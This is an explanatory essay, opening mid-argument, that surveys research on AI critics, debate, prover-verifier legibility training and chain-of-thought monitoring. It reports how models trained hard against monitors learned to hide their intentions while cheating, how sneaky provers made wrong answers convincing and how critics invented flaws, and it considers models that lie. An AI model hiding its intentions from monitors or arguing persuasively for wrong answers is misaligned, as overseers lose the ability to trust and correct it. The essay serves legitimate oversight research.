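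In 3-SAT, every wrong solution breaks at least one condition, and anyone can check a condition once somebody points to it. The model may have failed to point to a broken condition only because it had one attempt, so the positive gap does not show that it had knowledge it could never put into words. Giving the critic more attempts helped with summaries, but even when people saw eight critiques of each answer, their choices seemed to fall short of the discriminator's.

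The discriminator may also have had an unfair advantage on summaries. Saunders and colleagues point out that it might have learned to associate a particular labeller's writing style with flawed summaries. It would then score well without detecting any particular flaw, and a critic would have nothing to name. The people who rated the summaries were also fallible and missed hidden flaws.

Saunders and colleagues list "assuming articulable reasoning" among the limits of their approach. They warn that the gap could stay large even after much work on critiques, and that problems a model cannot put into words may be a core difficulty of alignment. They also describe a case where critique does better than recognition. If no programmer knows about a common security hole, a discriminator trained on programmers' labels will learn to ignore it. A critic could still point it out, and the programmers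 could then confirm it.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

These models were small by current standards and had learned only by imitating people. Later benchmarks often could not reveal a gap between detecting flaws and naming them, because they treated the two as one skill. *CriticBench* (2024) measured critique by a model's verdicts on answers, partly because reliable human ratings of critiques were expensive. *RealCritic* (2025) objected that a critique with a correct verdict can still be poor.

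In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored models' verdicts and reasons separately. They took pairs of answers that experts had compared and split each expert's explanation into separate points. They then had 19 models choose the better answer in each pair and list their main reasons. Another model counted how many of the expert's points appeared in each list. The best models matched only about 40% of the points.

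In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the answer the expert preferred. o3 noticed that the other answer exceeded the limit and omitted the product's name. o3-mini praised the better answer's emojis and its heading, which gave the length as fewer than 100 characters, but did not check the actual length.

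The 40% does not measure tacit knowledge, because a model may have good reasons that the expert left out, and a model limited to five reasons cannot match all of an expert's seven. o3-mini may also have reached the right verdict from the emojis and the heading, without detecting the flaws. But the result does mean that a judge model's accurate verdicts do not guarantee that it gives the right criticisms.

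Training on verdicts alone reduced the share of the experts' points that a model matched from 25% to 21%. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the expert's reasons. The match rose to 37%, and verdicts improved too. The smaller of two models averaged 82.9% accuracy on two benchmarks, compared with 76.8% after training on verdicts alone. When the team rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

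So having to give good reasons improved these judges' verdicts, which is the opposite of an articulation penalty. The reasons themselves improved much less outside the fields used in training. On creative writing, the match rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%, although training on verdicts alone had lowered it to 16.8%. *R-Align* (2026) also rewards a judge only when its verdict and reasons are both sound. *Judging the Justification* (2026) uses no human explanations and scores whether the stated reasons support the verdict.

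Mathematics now has tests that come closer to measuring the gap between detecting a flaw and naming it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) credits a model with finding an error only if it identifies the same defect as expert referees, and *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares a model's objections with experts' notes on each step. Researchers could use such data to count the flawed proofs that a model rejects without naming the real error. They would still have to find out whether the model had detected that error or rejected the proof for a bad reason.

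Model and human critiques can also be compared in matters of taste. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) describes a small model that praised the blurred background of a product photograph, when every human reviewer wanted more of the picture in focus. In the published examples, the models' critiques were fluent and much longer than people's, but several missed the main fault. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, named it and suggested the same remedies as people. The models that missed the fault seem more likely to have failed to detect it than to have failed to describe it. However, all of these tests compare models' critiques with criticisms that people have written down, so they leave out any flaw that people sense but cannot name.

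### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky and colleagues, tests whether critiques lead a weaker judge to accept the right answers. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline, called consultancy, has no critic. The tasks are 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out a rule from examples and produce a new grid.

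Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The table gives each type of error as a percentage of all verdicts, first in consultancy and then with the critic. The gain is the change in a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Gain |
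|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 16.0 → 8.7 | 3.5 → 3.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 18.3 → 8.3 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 27.7 → 18.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 13.5 → 13.5 | 4.6 → 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 13.3 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 7.5 | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairings, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while false rejections stayed about the same or fell slightly. Removing every speech after the critic's opening made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique. Simpler instructions for the judge reduced the larger Qwen pairing's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly because they improved the judge's performance without a critic.

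One programming problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The judge first accepted a faulty program after trying the sample cases and one trivial case of its own. The critic pointed out that the program set the minimum total too low. With three nodes the total must be at least 5, but the program would also accept 3 or 4. The judge then tested such a case and rejected the program.

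Naming a flaw is not enough if the judge doesn't check it. In a gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge replied, wrongly, that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. In a sample of its correct verdicts, this judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one.

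The low rate of false rejections is evidence against a large articulation penalty in code and logic. If models often found correct solutions that they could not defend, a critic that was free to object should have persuaded judges to reject many of them. With the critic present, the judges in the successful pairings rejected about 5% of the correct programs, none of Gemini's correct grids and one of Opus's 72 correct grids. They accepted between 22% and 47% of the wrong solutions. A model trained on these verdicts would earn more reward on average by giving correct solutions, even if correctness were not rewarded separately.

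The critics in these pairings also showed little sign of noticing flaws that they could not convey to the judges. The judges' scores were within 3 points of the critics' own agree-or-disagree verdicts, and the critics had themselves endorsed many of the wrong solutions that judges accepted. But the critics knew that they would have to defend their positions, so a critic with only a vague suspicion might have agreed with a wrong solution, and the experiment would have counted the flaw as undetected. Comparing the critics' stated positions with probes of their activations might distinguish flaws they suspected but did not report from flaws they missed.

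On the puzzles, the Opus judge rejected about a third of the correct grids when it saw only the finished solutions, but only 4% after the proposer had argued for them. The proposer could evidently argue convincingly for almost all of its correct grids. But its arguments also raised false acceptances from 16.0% to 27.7% of all verdicts, so some of the effect was persuasion that worked whether or not a grid was correct.

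These results may not carry over to other fields, a question Elasky and colleagues leave open. Much of the evidence is in the program or grid itself, so a judge can trace the program or compare the grid with the examples even if the proposer says nothing useful. The judge's instructions also protected correct programs by requiring a specific input on which a program failed before the judge could reject it, and by telling the judge to lean towards acceptance when in doubt. Dropping these rules barely changed the score with a critic in the larger Qwen pairing, though that score does not separate wrongful acceptances from wrongful rejections.

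Nobody can supply a failing input for a diagnosis, a forecast or an essay. A judge that still insisted on decisive proof would let most wrong answers pass, but accepting weaker objections would lead it to reject many right answers. In the retinal case, a critic could object to the verdict "male" by truthfully pointing out that the eye has fewer vessel branches than the midpoint between the male and female averages. If the counts follow bell curves of equal width, the critic could raise this objection against about 44% of correct "male" verdicts.

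### Criticising flaws that do not exist

A critic can also convincingly describe a flaw that does not exist. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and wrote an explanation of each. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and training rewarded the kinds they preferred.

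CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training answers that people had rated as flawless. But it also reported bugs that did not exist and flagged trivial issues, and longer critiques contained more of both.

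McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between catching real bugs and reporting false ones. They generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest sum of a predicted quality rating and a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus led to longer critiques, with more real bugs and more false ones. Contractors who edited the critic's output caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. Inserting bugs made critiques much easier to grade, but each inserted bug came with a written explanation, so this method gives a critic no practice with flaws that nobody can explain.

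Critics rarely invented flaws in the puzzle experiments of Elasky and colleagues, wrongly objecting to correct solutions in 0.8–1.7% of all cases. On code, they did so in 3.0–10.7% of all cases, and the weakest critic objected to about one in six correct programs. One critic traced a correct program but left out the step that reduced a counter, so it concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. A false account of a program is hard to spot without running the program, whereas a judge can test a false rule for a puzzle against several examples.

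Judges can invent flaws too. One judge rejected a correct program that both the proposer and the critic had endorsed, citing a bug that the preceding line of code prevented. Such errors could bring back an articulation penalty, because a model that cannot explain its correct answer will find it hard to rebut a false objection. Rewarding the critic for every rejection would make this worse by encouraging false objections.

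One remedy is to have another model check the critic. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to find errors in proofs and score each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first its reward depended only on how close its score was to an expert's. If a proof deserved 0.5, the verifier could earn full reward by giving that score, even if it invented the errors. The team therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported errors existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. As measured by this second model, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. Because the same model also supplied the reward, the verifier may have improved partly by learning what that model rates highly.

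Shao and colleagues later used the same check to label new proofs without human help. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and if the check confirmed none of the reported errors, the proof received a score of 1 and became training data for the next verifier. In their quality checks, these labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Such agreement is plausible for proofs, where a real error can usually be located. In a field where some flaws cannot be named, the same procedure would label answers with those flaws as correct, and training on the labels would teach the next critic to stop detecting them.

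## Training for legibility and what it costs

A critic has to work with an answer as the model wrote it. Legibility training changes how the model writes so that a weaker reader can tell its correct solutions from its incorrect ones. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school mathematics. In one of their problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The model has to find the father's age.

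The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier was far smaller. In the main experiments, its initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

### How the game works

Kirchner and colleagues wanted the prover and verifier to meet two conditions, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts all of its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Completeness alone is not enough, because a verifier that accepted everything could satisfy it. Real models meet neither condition fully, so the team looked for a prover that was usually right and usually accepted, and a verifier that was hard to fool.

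Each round of training starts with the verifier, which reads correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and learns to score the correct ones higher. The prover then trains against this verifier in two roles. Both roles are rewarded for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The round ends when the sneaky solutions score as well as the helpful ones. Both models then return to their starting point, and the next verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

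The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. In an early one, about how many glasses of lemonade a boy had left, the prover speculated that his relatives had put pressure on him. In a later one, two friends were sharing the cost of painting three rooms. The prover's only mistake was in dividing the 1,150 square feet of wall by the 400 square feet that a gallon covers, which it said was 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore concluded that the friends needed four gallons instead of three and would each pay $100 instead of $75.

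The method was sensitive to the verifier's size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions collapsed into repetition. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a very weak verifier may be unable to check anything, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

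### A reward that can favour the wrong answer

The theory behind the game puts two conditions on the reward. Let v be the verifier's score, and let q be 1 if a solution suits the prover's role and 0 if it does not. A correct solution suits the helpful role and an incorrect one suits the sneaky role. The reward r must then satisfy

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all v₁ and v₂, and

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

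For a helpful prover, the first line restates the earlier rule that any correct solution gets a higher reward than any incorrect one. The second line means that the more convincing of two correct solutions gets the higher reward.

The reward Kirchner and colleagues used in their main experiments breaks the first condition. They sampled a batch of solutions to one problem and subtracted the batch's average score from each score. A helpful solution with an above-average score earned the difference if it was correct and lost the same amount if it was incorrect. Every other solution earned −1, correct or not. An invented batch of four solutions, with an average score of 0.5, shows the effect.

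| Helpful prover's solution | Verifier's score | Difference from average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 2.0 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| Incorrect but plausible | 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Correct but unconvincing | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1 |
| Incorrect and unconvincing | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1 |

The correct but unconvincing solution earns no more than the worst solution in the batch, and less than an incorrect one that looks plausible. This can give a prover an incentive to switch answers even though the trainers have an answer key. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.7 to answer A, for which it can write only the unconvincing solution, and 0.3 to answer B, for which it can write the plausible one. Defending A earns −1 whether A is right or wrong. Defending B earns 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.16 on average, so the prover does better by defending B.

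The team also tried a reward that meets the first condition, in which a correct solution earns its score and an incorrect one earns −2. With the same scores, A would earn 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.53 and B would earn 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 2 = −1.13, so the prover would keep A. But the models trained less well with this reward. The helpful and sneaky provers soon developed different styles, which even a very small classifier could tell apart. A verifier can then score well by recognising the style, without learning to check any mathematics.

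The pressure to switch under the main reward has limits. The average covers only solutions to the same problem, so if a prover nearly always answers A, some of its cases for A will be above average and earn a positive reward. And an incorrect solution that scores more than one point above the average earns less than −1. The incentive therefore mostly affects problems where the prover gives several different answers and the wrong ones are only moderately convincing.

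### What contractors could check in 45 seconds

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained the prover for correctness alone. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

To measure legibility, the team gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected about 16,000 judgements. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on those of less trained models. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

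After prover-verifier training, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's, but the prover was less accurate than a model trained on correctness alone. Kim and Lee put its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained on correctness, and this gap of roughly 20 points is the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the prover-verifier game achieved half the improvement that training for correctness did, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

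The size of the tax depends on choices that have little to do with legibility. One network played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and its accuracy in the helpful role dropped towards the end of each round, possibly because it was also learning to produce wrong solutions. The team could have stopped training the comparison model earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read. The 45-second limit also put long solutions at a disadvantage even when they were clear, so contractors might have been able to check some of the solutions they misjudged if they had been given five minutes.

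Removing the answer key from the reward gave worse results. In one variation, the prover earned only the verifier's score (w = 0 in the earlier calculation). In each round, the team trained the prover until fewer than a fifth of its answers were correct, then used its solutions to train the next verifier. The verifiers generally became harder to exploit, but a small pilot found no clear improvement in how well people could judge the solutions. The pilot had design flaws. For example, the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result.

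### Problems with short proofs

The missing 20 points are weak evidence that legibility training penalises tacit knowledge, because every problem in the set has a short proof, unlike the retinal network's verdicts. Finding the age of Shawna's father, for example, takes two easily checked multiplications, 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 9 = 45. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a field in which people can justify conclusions in words, and they give face recognition as an example where people can't.

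A short proof can exist even if the model cannot write it. The model trained for correctness reached right answers through working that people could not follow, and perhaps it could not have defended some of those answers. But a simpler explanation is that solving a problem in several ways helps catch mistakes, and a prover that must hand over one clean solution has no room to check its work this way. Kirchner and colleagues similarly note that they may have overestimated the legibility tax because they required the model's working to serve as its final explanation.

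The test proposed for debate could also separate the two explanations here. Researchers would select the problems where the starting model's usual answer is correct but the verifier scores it lower than some wrong answer, then check whether the helpful prover moved towards the higher-scoring wrong answers.

### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

If a model loses accuracy because it has to solve and explain at the same time, separating the two tasks should restore that accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. Kim and Lee tested it with a solver and a "translator" that both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from 2023.

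Kim and Lee first trained the solver for correctness alone and then froze it. The translator reads a problem and the solver's rough working, and writes a clean solution for an even smaller verifier. It too has a sneaky version, which tries to make a wrong answer convincing. Kim and Lee gave the sneaky translator the true answer so that it could avoid being right without solving the problem. They also loosened the definition of completeness, which Kirchner and colleagues had defined as requiring the prover to be right every time. Kim and Lee required only that the verifier accept the prover's solution when it is right, so a model can be wrong about some problems and still count as checkable.

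The translated answers were almost exactly as accurate as the solver's, and far more accurate than those of a single model trained to do both jobs. *Think, Verbalize, then Speak*, by Woo, Lee and colleagues (2025), makes a similar comparison for answers meant to be read aloud, with short sentences and no formulas. They compared training one model to give such answers directly with letting it reason as usual and having a second model turn the reasoning into speech.

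| Study and task | Solving only | One model for both jobs | Solver and rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lee, school mathematics | 57.0% | 22.3% | 56.9% |
| Woo and colleagues, school mathematics | 92.7% | 68.7% | 93.2% |
| Woo and colleagues, university science | 50.7% | 22.0% | 47.4% |

The speech experiment helps to settle Kim and Lee's doubt about their own single model, which had no room to reason before its proof. Both speech designs ended with about equally short answers to the school problems, 45 words from the single model and 42 from the rewriter, compared with 154 words of ordinary reasoning. Yet their accuracy differed by more than 24 points. A short, plain answer therefore cost little in itself, and what mattered was whether the model had worked through the problem first. (The single model had also trained on summaries written by a different model, which may have harmed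 it in other ways.)

A fairer test of joint training would let the prover reason in private before writing its proof, and reward it for both the answer and the proof. Neither study ran this test. Until someone does, the single model's loss cannot be attributed to the demand for legibility alone.

The translator's accuracy also does not show that its solutions were legible. Its prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so their 99.8% agreement is unsurprising. Without a human test, readers can judge legibility only from Kim and Lee's published samples, and one of them is not encouraging. In that sample, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator wrote down 42, calculated 3 × 42 = 126, and then answered 168. The sneaky translator wrote the same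 two steps and answered 126. Neither solution shows whether the two numbers should be added, which is the only step that separates the correct solution from the incorrect one.

Rewriting can also reduce accuracy. On the university science questions, Woo and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about three points with a 3-billion-parameter rewriter and by almost nine with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. They suggest this was because the material was difficult and unlike anything in the rewriter's training data. A rewriter may well garble a solution it does not understand. Copying only the final answer would preserve accuracy without explaining anything.

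### When there is no proof to write

Suppose the solver is the retinal network and its verdict is "male". A translator can present the little evidence there is, such as a darker rim around the optic disc, invent more convincing evidence, or report that it has no adequate argument. The verdict stays the same in each case, so accuracy does not fall, but the judge may not accept it.

Kim and Lee's reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's score. The translator never gets a higher reward by changing the solver's answer, but when the solver is right, it gets one by making a more convincing case. It was instructed to follow the solver's reasoning, though the reward did not depend on whether it had. This hardly matters on a school problem, since a valid proof is valid whoever thought of it. For the retinal verdict, the translator would learn to make up reasons, as long as the verifier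 scored them highly.

A good verifier would stop accepting these explanations. If the sneaky translator can write an equally good case for "female", a verifier that relies on the written case must either accept both cases, which breaks soundness, or reject both, which breaks completeness. It can meet both conditions only if it can determine the right verdict without the explanation.

Suppose a solver answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, but only 700 of the right answers have a proof that the verifier can check. A perfectly strict verifier accepts those 700 and rejects the other 300. The solver's accuracy is still 80%, and every accepted answer is correct. But the rejected answers include 100 right ones and 200 wrong ones, and the user cannot tell from the proofs which are which.

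This loss, in which the solver fails to convince the judge, is milder than an articulation penalty. If the solver had switched answers, it would have given 100 wrong answers in place of the right ones. Because it didn't, the right answers are still on record for anyone who finds another reason to trust them.

The protection depends on training the solver for correctness, which requires an answer key. Where no key exists, trainers might instead reward the solver whenever the verifier accepts a translation of its answer. The 100 right answers without a proof would then receive no reward, and the solver would have the usual incentive to replace them with answers that are easier to defend. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained to be legible in fields with known answers would stay legible in fields without them. They trained on a single set of school problems, so they could not test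 this.

### Reading the working itself

A translator leaves the solver free to reason in any way that works. That suits a judge who only wants to check the result, but some overseers want to read the original reasoning to see whether a model is cheating or planning something harmful. Without pressure to keep it readable, that reasoning might drift into a form that people cannot follow.

Readable reasoning can also misrepresent how a model reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes whether a person can read the reasoning from whether it reflects the model's actual process. If a model clearly explained carrying the one but had added the numbers another way, its explanation would be readable but wouldn't reflect how it got the answer.

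Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained small models on questions paired with wrong reasoning and right answers. One question asked where a man had worked during the year he spent at a certain university. The model cited an irrelevant job he had held six years earlier, then correctly named a museum in Armenia. A judge who checked the reasoning would have rejected a correct answer. Because the researchers trained the model to do this, the example shows that an answer can fail to follow from the reasoning written above it, but not how often that happens without such training.

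The same team also trained models on four kinds of reasoning text and asked 100 people, 25 for each kind, to rate how easy the text was to understand. The long, rambling reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, produced the most accurate models but got the worst ratings: 3.39 out of 5 for interpretability and 4.59 out of 5 for mental effort. Summaries and tidy step-by-step versions were easier to read but produced less accurate models. This finding applies to models that learn from the text. It does not show that DeepSeek-R1 itself would have been less accurate if it had written more clearly.

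Some evidence suggests that accuracy and legibility conflict only slightly. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training for correctness alone produced the least legible reasoning of any method it compared, 2.1 points below the baseline. But every method scored above 90, so all of the reasoning was fairly legible by this measure. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes the broader claim that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that the reasoning can be checked or that it affects the answer. It also reports that training a model on worked examples made its reasoning more likely to contain concrete steps and explicit calculations.

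### Whether stronger models are harder to follow

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how readable the reasoning of 12 open models was by checking whether a much weaker model could use it. They gave the weaker model increasing portions of the reasoning, starting with the first few per cent, and recorded at each point whether it could finish the problem correctly. Reasoning that skips steps should help the weaker model less than reasoning that spells them out. The test covered about 84,000 pieces of reasoning on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic questions from law school admission tests.

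More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of twelve for usefulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, while Magistral Small ranked in the middle for accuracy and last for usefulness. Across the twelve models' overall rankings, the correlation is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance.

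The study also compares different models from different companies, so it cannot show what any one of them would lose by writing more helpfully. A model might skip steps because it doesn't need them, and including them might only make its text longer. The researchers used only problems that all the large models had solved, which is sensible for comparing explanations but excludes problems where requiring clarity might have changed the answer.

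One of their findings does bear on tacit knowledge. Reasoning that helped a weak model finish a problem also tended to help a weak monitor verify it, but this link was weaker when the reasoning depended on facts rather than procedures. A reader can follow a calculation step by step, but if the crucial step is a recalled fact, explaining it more fully does little to help a reader who does not know whether the fact is true.

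### OpenAI's monitorability tax

*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, used "monitorability tax" for what developers give up by leaving a model's reasoning alone. The reason to leave it alone was that strong training against a monitor had taught models to hide their intentions while they kept cheating. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* used the phrase in a different sense, closer to the legibility tax.

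A large model that reasons briefly can be about as capable as a smaller model that reasons at length. The smaller model is easier to monitor, probably because more of its thinking has to pass through the text. But it uses more computing power, and the large model would give slightly better answers if it used the same amount to reason for longer. The tax is what the overseer gives up by choosing the smaller model. OpenAI describes the loss of capability as small and the gain in monitorability as large.

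Two limits affect how far this applies to the articulation penalty. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one departed noticeably from the trend. More importantly, it measured capability on mathematics, science and programming, where written reasoning helps. On tasks such as learning a hidden grammar, where written reasoning can lower accuracy, a small model that writes more might be a poor substitute for a large one that recognises the pattern, and the tax could be much higher.

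OpenAI also looked at whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor. In two of its large training runs, monitorability rose early on and then changed little. It scored monitorability by multiplying the share of real cases a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same score and treats monitorability as a possible by-product of training for correct answers.

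That can be consistent with the unintelligible solutions Kirchner and colleagues reported, because the two kinds of study measure different things. A monitor may easily detect that a model relied on a hint, even in reasoning too long and disorderly for a person to check in 45 seconds. The newer models also write their reasoning separately from the answer they give the user, so the reasoning can be untidy even when the answer is clear.

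An overseer can also question a model after it has answered. OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, and this made them easier to monitor, especially when their initial reasoning was brief. Reading the new reasoning helped more than reading only the reply. The questions take extra computing power but don't reduce accuracy, because the answer is already fixed. They can only recover reasons that the model had but did not write down.

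### Garbled reasoning

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 paper by Arun Jose, described models whose reasoning turned into apparent nonsense but still ended in an answer. DeepSeek-R1 was a leading example. Such reasoning is the most striking evidence of a conflict between accuracy and readability. If the apparent nonsense helped a model reach its answer, forcing the model to write plainly would make it less accurate.

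In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated Jose's experiment on the same 100 science questions, changing only the company that hosted DeepSeek-R1. The average illegibility score from an AI grader fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of responses scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to zero. Accuracy rose slightly, from 36.6% to 40.5%, and the share of clearly wrong answers dropped from 40.3% to 28.8%.

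The improvement was greatest on questions where the original reasoning was least legible. Where that reasoning averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of the first host's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the second's. The most likely explanation is that the first host had set the model up badly, which made its reasoning harder to read and its answers less accurate. Jose found this convincing and accepted that the paper had not properly supported some of its claims.

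Jose still worried that garbled reasoning might help a model compared with no reasoning, even if clear reasoning would help it more. But the penalty for requiring readable text depends on how a model that reasons freely compares with the same model held to readable text. Researchers could test this by generating many responses to each question, keeping only the ones that a grader finds legible, and seeing whether accuracy changes. Jose had already tried something similar, with 100 responses to each of 100 questions. Overall, legible responses were about as likely to be right as illegible ones, but on many individual questions they were clearly more or clearly less accurate.

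## Ways to give weight to a belief that comes without an argument

When a model keeps an answer that it cannot defend, the judge's only evidence is the model's assertion. The simplest policy is to give that assertion no weight. The judge has good reason to do this because the belief may depend on a shortcut that worked in training and will fail elsewhere, or the model may be lying.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier that researchers deliberately trained to rely on a misleading cue. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were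 right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, but only three did after the group saw which parts of each picture had led to the prediction.

The sample was small and the classifier unusually bad, but the same paper also describes a shortcut that arose by accident. A program that sorted newsgroup posts by whether they came from a Christian or an atheist group classified 94.0% of the posts in its test set correctly. The posts contained giveaways such as authors' names and message headers. On websites about the same two subjects, the program was right only 57.3% of the time. A second version, trained after the researchers deleted many of the giveaways, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites. Someone choosing between the two by their accuracy on the posts would therefore have picked the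 one that did worse on the websites.

In both cases the explanations came from a separate method that identified what had influenced the classifier. Rewarding a model for persuading a judge would give it no incentive to mention the snow, and it might cite ears and fur instead. Asking for an argument therefore exposes a shortcut only if the argument gives the real grounds for the answer or an opponent notices the snow.

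Lies are harder to guard against when a debater gives no argument. A judge can't check "I can just tell" the way it can check the steps of an argument, and honest and dishonest debaters can both say it. If the judge gives the claim any weight, training will favour whichever model states it more confidently.

### Treatments that nobody could explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine has long accepted accurate methods without explanations, and is right to. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain.

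London also points out that good explanations have done harm. Breast cancer surgeons used to remove as much tissue as they could, because a plausible theory implied this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A that doctors hoped would protect them. More of them developed cancer than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. A judge who heard only the arguments for these treatments would have approved both.

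London proposes that regulators approve an opaque system only for the particular task on which researchers have tested it. Those tests should use data from varied settings, compare the system with current practice in a trial, and continue after hospitals start using it.

One of London's examples shows why the task matters. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than average. The data supported this because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. The network was therefore right about who would die under current practice, but that accuracy was no evidence that it could tell who could safely go home, and it would have been dangerously wrong if used to decide that.

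*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. Opacity is less worrying when an overseer reads a model's answers before acting on them, provided the overseer has a way to catch mistakes without an explanation.

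A record of success can justify trust in an unexplained belief, but only if someone other than the model established the correct answers. The test questions should resemble the new ones and vary enough for likely shortcuts to fail, for instance by including huskies on snow to test a classifier that might identify wolves by the snow. The field must also have the stable cues and clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein required before trusting a person's intuition.

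The record also has to be long. A system that errs 3% of the time will get through 100 tests without a mistake about one time in twenty. Even a long record is weak evidence about rare, deliberate failures. A reader of Paul Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) imagined a model that gives a catastrophic answer very occasionally and at random. If it does so once in 10,000 answers on average, it has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 checks and a 63% chance of giving at least one such answer in the next 10,000 uses. Christiano agreed that this kind of testing bounds only the average quality of the answers.

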